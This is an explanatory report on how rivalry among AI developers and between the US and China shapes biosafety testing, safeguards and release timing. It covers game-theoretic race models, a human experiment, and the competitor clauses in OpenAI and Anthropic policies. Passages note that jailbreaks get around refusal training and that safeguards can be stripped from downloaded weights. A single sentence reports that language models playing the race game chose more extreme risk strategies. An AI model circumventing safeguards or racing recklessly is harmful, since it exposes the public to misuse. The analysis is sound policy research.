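# How competition between AI developers and between countries affects safety testing, release decisions and biological safeguards

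## Who is competing, and what biological safeguards are

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for customers, investors and staff. Because the strongest of them are in the United States and China, the two governments also treat the contest as a national one. The models can write software and explain medical results, but they also contain a lot of knowledge about biology, some of which could help a person make a weapon. Developers therefore test their models for this danger before release and build in protections. Both take time and money that a company might prefer to spend on getting ahead of its competitors. People disagree about whether competition weakens the tests and protections, and nobody can settle the question without knowing how close the competitors are to each other and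 what the protections consist of.

### Two layers of competition

AI companies in the United States compete with one another. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing field of dozens in China. The three are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose laboratory is Google DeepMind. Their nearest American challengers are Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

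These companies release similarly capable models at close to the same time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Between 5 February and 23 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each released at least one model that scored between 155 and 160. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day and scored less than a point apart. When scores are this close, a company can lose the top position by delaying a release for a few weeks.

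The other layer of competition is between the United States and China. The Chinese developers include large technology firms (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok) and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. Most of the Chinese developers release their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

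American politicians and executives both base their arguments on the size of the US lead over China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, favours a slower pace but argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers will pass them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

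### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts estimate how many months American models lead Chinese ones by finding the earliest American model that scored as well as the best Chinese model and counting the time between their release dates. The result depends heavily on which tests and models they include.

Epoch AI applies its index directly to the two countries and has a separate figure comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. Two government bodies run their own tests. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is a newsletter analysis from late 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reports on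 Stanford University's yearly AI Index.

| Source | What it compares | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | Many benchmarks in one index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | The same index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed frontier models | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
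| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the US frontier, April 2026 | A suite of benchmarks in several fields | About 8 months |
| ChinaTalk | China and the US, late 2026 | None of its own; builds on Epoch AI's average | 6 to 7 months |
| Caixin Global | Top US and Chinese models | Difference in score, not in time | 2.7% |

The four-month figure compares two ways of releasing a model, not two countries. But the strongest open-weight models of spring 2026, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, were Chinese, so the figure suggests that China trailed by less in those months than it has on average since 2023.

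Testers disagree more about whether the gap is narrowing or widening than about its size. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI found that the gap had widened. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares CAISI's claim with an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, where the gap has stayed roughly constant. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested a newer Chinese model, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the latest frontier models. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, interpreted the result as a lag of about six months on cyber skills and put the overall lag at six to eight months in an interview published by the think tank, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*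 (2026).

By the end of 2026, most published estimates put Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, though the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk adds its own estimate of about two months to Epoch AI's average, because American companies often keep finished models in-house for months, which release dates don't reflect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also gives six to seven months, citing an Epoch AI comparison of GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. It forecasts a gap of up to nine months as Washington restricts access to chips and American companies block distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

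Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) contrasts Stanford's figure with Sacks's six to nine months, but both can be right. When the best models score close together near the top of a test, gaining a couple of points may take half a year.

None of these figures measures how much a model can help with biological weapons. Expecting a Chinese model to reach a given biological ability six or seven months after an American one means extrapolating from tests of other skills.

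### The biological threat and how developers test for it

Biorisk here means the risk that an AI model helps someone make or release a biological weapon. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes how abilities that once belonged to state programmes are spreading through cheaper DNA synthesis, laboratory automation, and AI that supplies biological knowledge or helps with design.

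Many frontier developers publish a safety policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. Eleven list biological weapons among the dangers they cover. None of the twelve is from a Chinese company.

These policies repeatedly describe two threats. In the first, a novice with basic scientific training uses an AI model to make a known biological agent. The concern is that more people could succeed if a model gave them the guidance they would otherwise need from a teacher or experienced colleague. In the second, a team of experts uses a model to design a new agent. Far fewer people could attempt this, but the harm could be greater because existing vaccines and treatments might not work. Companies use both cases to set capability thresholds,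 which are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards.

The relevant measure in either case is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. A model that repeats textbook material provides little uplift, because people can already read the textbook.

The cheapest way to test for uplift is a question benchmark, which compares a model's score with that of human experts on a fixed set of questions about subjects such as laboratory methods. Developers can repeat it on every new version. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller American developer, rely heavily on such scores in their policies. However, correct written answers are weak evidence that a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory.

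In expert red-teaming, biologists and security specialists question the model as an attacker would and judge whether its answers would really help. Other testers try to break the safeguards. Red-teaming can find dangers that a fixed list of questions would miss, but the results depend on the judgement of a few people.

Of these methods, uplift trials come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone carry out a harmful task. Researchers give one group of participants the model and another only the internet, then compare how well they do at a safe substitute for that task. Trials are also the slowest and most expensive method.

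All of these tests can mislead if the tester fails to draw out what the model can do. A model that refuses every question scores zero even if it could answer them, so developers often test a version that does not refuse. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to test for full capability. A company that hurries this work can underestimate a danger even if it runs every test on its list.

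### The safeguards

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. It costs little to run, but users keep finding phrasings, called jailbreaks, that get around it. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A stricter classifier lets fewer of these through but also blocks some legitimate biologists.

Access controls screen users rather than text. A company can verify identities, ban accounts, or limit its most capable biological functions to researchers it has checked. Developers can also filter the training data, removing hazardous material before the model learns from it, though this may remove useful science too. Security measures protect the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or access controls.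 Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which the company first activated in May 2025 because of biological and chemical risk, combine classifiers, access controls and security measures.

Most biological safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that anyone who has the weights can remove built-in safeguards fairly easily, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* makes the same point about enforcement after a download. Filtering the training data holds up better because users cannot switch it off, though further training may restore some of the missing knowledge.

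### What "weaker" means, and what would show that rivalry caused it

A company under competitive pressure can run fewer or shorter tests. It can raise a capability threshold so that some models no longer need the stronger safeguards the old rule required. It can also weaken the safeguards themselves, for example by setting a classifier to block less. Finally, it can disclose less about its testing, which doesn't by itself make a model more dangerous but leaves outsiders unable to check for the other changes.

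Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the file from everyone who has copied it, whereas it can tighten a classifier later. A faster release does not by itself belong on this list, because a company with more testers or better tools may release sooner without giving up any safety.

To blame rivalry for a weakening that leads to harm, one needs evidence for three links:

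1. A rival's conduct affected a decision.
2. The decision changed testing, safeguards or release.
3. The change made biological harm more likely.

Suppose a developer learns that a competitor will launch on Thursday and moves its launch forward by a week. Internal messages naming the competitor would show that it influenced the decision. But the developer may have made up the week by shortening its marketing schedule or its cyber tests, and still run its biological tests in full. Even if it cut the biological tests, the model may have been too weak to help anyone cause biological harm, or its classifiers may have blocked the dangerous requests. Or a rival's model with the same ability may already have been free to download, in which case the marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other models and sources already make possible, would be small.

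Each link needs a different kind of evidence. Statements, documents and timing can be evidence of motive, though a company with no rivals would still have reasons to want revenue early. Test results and policy changes can show what happened to safety work if the company publishes them. Harm is the hardest to establish because biological attacks are rare, so researchers have to rely on uplift trials and on judgements about the barriers that remain outside the model, such as DNA order screening.

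A competitor's conduct can also lead a company to add protection. Whether competition weakens or strengthens protection, each route discussed below, from company policies to government rules, is judged by how many of the three links its evidence supports. An executive's remark about competitors may show a motive. Showing an effect on safety work requires a documented change in testing, safeguards or release, and connecting that effect to biological harm requires evidence about what people can do with the resulting model.

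## Why competitors may choose less safety: models and an experiment

Two developers can both want careful testing and still do less of it, because each fears what the other will do. Game theorists and economists have modeled this problem by assuming what each competitor wants and knows, then working out what each will choose. Their models can show that a motive to cut safety makes sense and what would strengthen it, but not that a real company acts on it. Most of the models concern accidents with very powerful AI, so their assumptions need checking before anyone applies them to biological weapons.

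### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later work on AI races often cites. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding one unit of safety slows a team as much as losing one unit of capability.

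After that, only the winner's precautions matter. With probability s the winner's AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

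Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by D and has chosen safety s1. The follower can win only if it sets its own safety below s1 − D, which leaves it with two options:

- It can undercut the leader. It then wins with a safety level just below s1 − D, so its expected payoff is about s1 − D.
- It can concede. The leader's AI then works with probability s1, and the follower gets 1 − e if it does, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)s1.

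Undercutting pays if s1 − D > (1 − e)s1, which simplifies to s1 > D/e. A leader that wants to stay in front can therefore afford at most

s1 = min(1, D/e).

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, with Δ in place of D. They apply it to any number of teams, because the leader only has to worry about the team in second place.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth about 0.4 to the follower, while conceding would be worth only 0.3. When the leader chooses 0.4, winning and conceding are worth the same to the follower, so it has no reason to undercut. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8. With the original lead, raising enmity to 1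 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

The more capable team wins in all three cases. It gives up safety only to stop the other team from overtaking it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other, until neither can gain by cutting further. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

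### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

To compare races of different sizes, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is small, skimping can easily make the difference. They then solve the model for three states of knowledge. Setting μ to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

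| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger in every row here, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. The weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

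In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, and it cuts most when the race is closest. Whether it's safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters. Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing where both are low and more secrecy where either is high, though they warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

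AI companies are closer to the last column than the first. They can all run public benchmarks on each other's released models, and in early 2026 the leading American models scored within a few points of one another. When the lead is close to zero, D/e is too, unless enmity is also very low.

### Keeping the lead or reducing the hostility

The ratio D/e supports two policies that people usually argue for separately: protecting the American lead over China and improving relations between the two countries. A larger lead (D) gives the leader more room for safety, and halving enmity (e) improves safety as much as doubling the lead does.

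But a single policy can change both the lead and the enmity between rivals. Suppose a government restricts a rival's access to technology and raises its own side's lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If the restrictions also raise enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.375. The race becomes slightly more dangerous even though the lead has grown by half. Whether export controls on chips have this effect is an empirical question, and nobody has measured e for the United States and China. But counting only the months gained ignores any effect on enmity.

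Armstrong and colleagues favour lowering enmity. They suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims, and merging teams into joint projects. Merging teams would also reduce the number of competitors.

The case for keeping the lead assumes that speed has no value beyond winning, so a leader in the model spends all of its spare lead on safety. A real company with a six-month lead could spend the time on testing, but it could also release early and collect six months of extra revenue, or try to extend the lead to nine months. A longer lead therefore doesn't by itself give a developer a reason to be more careful.

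### When competitors can respond to each other

Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model makes only one choice, whereas real developers make many and can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above this threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

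The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race ahead of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. They cannot sustain a steady pace together, because either would gain by breaking away.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. What each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.
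- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows, the leader would gain by easing off for a while.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Measured against their starting profit, two level firms would each earn 0.40 if they paced together and about 0.345 if they raced. If one firm instead has a small lead over a rival that always races, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing again, compared with 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep both firms in a race that each would rather avoid.

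Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety progress helps because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk. When firms develop models internally and reveal them only after a lag, a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a similar result. When disaster risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each holds out for the other to quit.

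This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues less than it seems to. If each side chooses only once, news that a rival is close can only tempt a leader to cut safety. If both sides can respond to each other, the same news lets a firm slow down without fearing that its rival is secretly pulling ahead. The second case seems closer to the situation of AI companies, which release new models every few months. But American companies often wait months before releasing a finished model, and that kind of lag makes restraint hard to sustain.

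*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) approaches the same problem without equations. It lists five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate: they trust each other to do so, mutual caution would bring large benefits, a company would lose little by being cautious alone, it would gain little by exploiting the caution of others, and everyone would suffer badly if nobody were careful. Under these conditions, companies that would otherwise have reason to match each other's haste can have reason to match each other's caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard increases the harm when nobody is careful, and a short lag before firms reveal new models reduces the gain from exploiting others' caution.

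### Markets with several companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how market structure affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

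The model also has a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below that size, but above it they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes its arrival more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three companies. Each company puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

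In Gan's model, an industry acting as one would accept another month of delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for what the industry loses by waiting. A racing company would accept the delay only for a reduction of 8.3 points. Part of the difference arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, but most of it arises because the companies are competing for a prize. The three racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

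These figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into capability research and set the strength of the contest to match, so the size of the contest's effect follows largely from the assumed speed. If a full-speed race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Removing the contest for the prize then accounts for 44% of the gain on average, down from 65% in the main version.

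In the main version of Gan's model, a larger number of companies finish sooner but at higher risk. Two companies take nearly 28 months, with a 53% risk, while four or five finish in under 15 months, with an 81% risk. Gan gives each added company its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total, but the two models reach similar conclusions about crowded markets.

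More surprisingly, requiring every company to do more safety research speeds up the race in Gan's model. When the safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the companies raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving less for their customers, because the added safety makes it less risky to go faster. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54%, but with a common limit on speed the same safety share would bring it to about 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to slow the companies little, because it covers safety audits but doesn't limit their speed.

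Better safeguards against biological misuse could lead a company to release a model sooner or train a stronger one, which would cancel part of the safeguards' benefit. How much is lost depends on whether the safeguards reduce the concern that was holding the company back.

### People playing the race

Han and three co-authors modelled the AI race as a repeated game in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In each round, a developer acts either SAFE or UNSAFE. Acting UNSAFE is faster and saves the cost of precautions but adds to the risk of a setback. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a two-player version for money.

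The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. Many timed out or failed a comprehension test, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

Each player took the part of a company racing one competitor. A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Each round also paid a small sum in experimental currency, 100 units of which were worth £2:

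| Player's choice | Competitor chose Safe | Competitor chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split them. The winner then faced a possible setback that would take away everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds with a 60% maximum therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything. A losing player faced no setback.

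Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. They found neither effect. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%, a difference that could easily be chance (Cohen's d = −0.03, where 0.2 counts as a small effect).

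The 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other two groups was small to moderate (d of 0.34 and 0.32) and only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so people responded to risk, but weakly. Even when the maximum risk was 60%, players chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each, compared with about 27 each for two who always chose Unsafe.

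Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for what did predict Unsafe choices, and the clearest predictor was the competitor's last move. In their fullest model, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the competitor had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). This looks like the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues described, in which each side cuts safety because the other did.

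The finding in the title, that falling behind drives people to Unsafe choices, has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so a player who trailed was more likely to take the risk. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with those in front slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler model that ignores these combinations of lead and last move shows no tendency for trailing players to take more risks.

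The evidence for the competitor's influence is also somewhat uncertain. The effect shrinks and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. They call these findings exploratory and caution against interpreting them as causal.

A larger limitation is that the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from rivalry, because every player had a rival and the rules of the contest were the same in all three groups. Choosing Unsafe also earned players more in every round, whatever the competitor did, so even a player with no interest in winning had a reason to choose it. The experiment is best read as evidence that people in a race may copy each other's risks.

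*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same game and extended it to more than two companies. The models played more extreme strategies than people did, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for human decision-makers in this kind of research.

### Do precautions cost speed?

All of these models assume that safety slows a developer down or uses resources that would have made it faster. The size of this effect matters more than any other number in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, because D measures the lead in units of safety. If dropping every precaution would save a developer T months, a lead of L months is a lead of L/T in the model.

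If all precautions together take two months, a six-month lead gives D = 3, and the leader can maintain complete safety however hostile the race is. With a one-week lead, D is only about 0.12, and at an enmity of 0.5 the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.23. On these numbers, an American developer has a strong reason to skip a two-month precaution because of another American company, but no reason to skip it because of China, which is much more than two months behind. The months are hypothetical, but the conclusion holds for any precaution that takes much less time than the lead over China and more time than the lead over the nearest American rival.

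Biological safeguards also differ in the resources they require. A test that must finish before release takes time, so it fits the models well. A classifier uses computing power, but it may not delay a release if the company builds it while the AI model is still in training. Some precautions may even bring in business, if customers prefer a supplier they consider safe. The models explain little about these precautions, since a company would adopt them with or without a rival.

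### Who suffers when something goes wrong?

The models and the experiment also differ in whose carelessness causes harm and who pays for it:

| Source | Whose conduct creates the danger | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner | Every team |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Whichever firm is ahead | Both firms |
| Gan | Every company | Every company |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | The winner | Only the winner |

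None of these matches the misuse of a released model. If someone used an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection with the developer. The developer might face lawsuits, new regulation and a ruined reputation, and its staff could fall ill too. But it could survive, and its competitors might lose nothing or even gain customers.

A race cuts further into safety when developers expect to bear less of the harm, as a small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows. They assume that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Suppose instead that each team keeps a tenth of what it would otherwise have had. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the most safety the leader can maintain without being overtaken falls from 0.4 to about 0.29, because the follower loses less if its recklessness causes a disaster. If each team keeps half, it falls to 0.2. It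 goes no lower, because at 0.2 the follower cannot win even with no precautions. Liability rules could therefore matter as much as the size of the lead.

In the experiment, a setback fell entirely on the player who had taken the risks, so players had more personal reason for caution than a developer whose model harms strangers. They still chose Unsafe more than half of the time. But losers were exempt from setbacks, so a player could also avoid the risk by coming second. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that at a maximum risk of 90%, staying half a step behind a reckless competitor is better than beating it. A developer can't avoid the risk of misuse this way, because a model that comes second in the market can still help someone make a weapon.

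Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that only the winner's precautions count fails for the same reason. Several companies can release models with the same dangerous ability within a few months of each other, and an attacker can pick the one with the weakest safeguards. A careful leader therefore protects the public mainly until a careless follower catches up. This weakens the argument that a long lead for a responsible developer is enough, and strengthens the argument for lowering enmity or agreeing on common standards, since those can improve the follower's safeguards too.

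### Do online players resemble companies?

Unlike a person playing for a £2 prize, a company with thousands of employees has a board, lawyers and safety staff who can object to a decision, and published policies that outsiders can hold it to. It also has much more at stake, which could make it more or less cautious. Fernández Domingos and Han note that real races involve many actors, regulation and concern for reputation, all of which their game leaves out.

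The information the players had may matter more than who they were. After every round, each player saw whether the competitor had chosen Safe or Unsafe and how much risk it had built up. An AI company can see when a rival releases a model and how well the model scores, but usually not how long the rival spent on biological tests or which ones it skipped. It therefore can't copy a rival's shortcuts as directly as the players could, and may instead guess at them from how quickly the rival releases models. This could lead to less copying than in the experiment, or to more if companies assume a rival skipped tests when it simply worked faster.

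## Clauses in company safety policies that depend on rivals

A competitor clause is a provision that makes a developer's safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both included one in their published safety policies, stating in advance what they will do if they believe a rival has skipped safety work. These clauses are unusually direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because the companies wrote them themselves. It is harder to establish whether they have weakened any protection against biological weapons, and much depends on the wording.

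### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. In biology, a model reaches High when it can give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. It reaches Critical when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can use laboratory equipment to carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It requires them during development as well for a Critical model, and promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

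The competitor clause is an exception to these rules. It covers the case in which another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability and doesn't add comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that field, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
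3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the clause may not allow this. It lets OpenAI adjust the level of safeguards, whereas the rule for a Critical biological model is to halt development, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether the clause can lift the halt. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't specify how much more likely such harm must become for the increase in risk to count as "meaningful".

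OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The group considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The four conditions don't apply to this judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may summarise or redact it, so a rival's carelessness could change a close decision without anyone outside the company noticing.

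OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should know if it happens. The company tightened its requirements in the framework's biggest test so far. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity, and called for stronger safeguards. That decision concerned hacking rather than biology, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a competitor released a biological model without safeguards.

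OpenAI may change or remove the competitor clause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company promised to "evolve" the framework, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the plan as a rewrite. The changes OpenAI outlined concern monitoring, model behaviour and the security of its research systems, and the company didn't mention the clause. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

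OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, limits the clause's effect. Its upper two biological tiers repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. Even if the company relaxed its voluntary standard because of a rival, it would still have to satisfy the regulators.

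### From an emergency exception to a conditional pause

Anthropic began with a stricter promise and a much narrower exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Anthropic originally defined levels of capability, matched each with safeguards, and committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

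The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. A commercial competitor with poor safeguards would not have met this description.

In October 2024, a footnote in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy extended the policy's exception to cover ordinary competition. It applied if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's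 clause, added six months later, uses the same reasoning but requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with its main pledge, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Its stated reasons did not include competition. A company can reduce a safeguard for reasons unrelated to a race, so the timing of a change is not enough to establish why the company made it.

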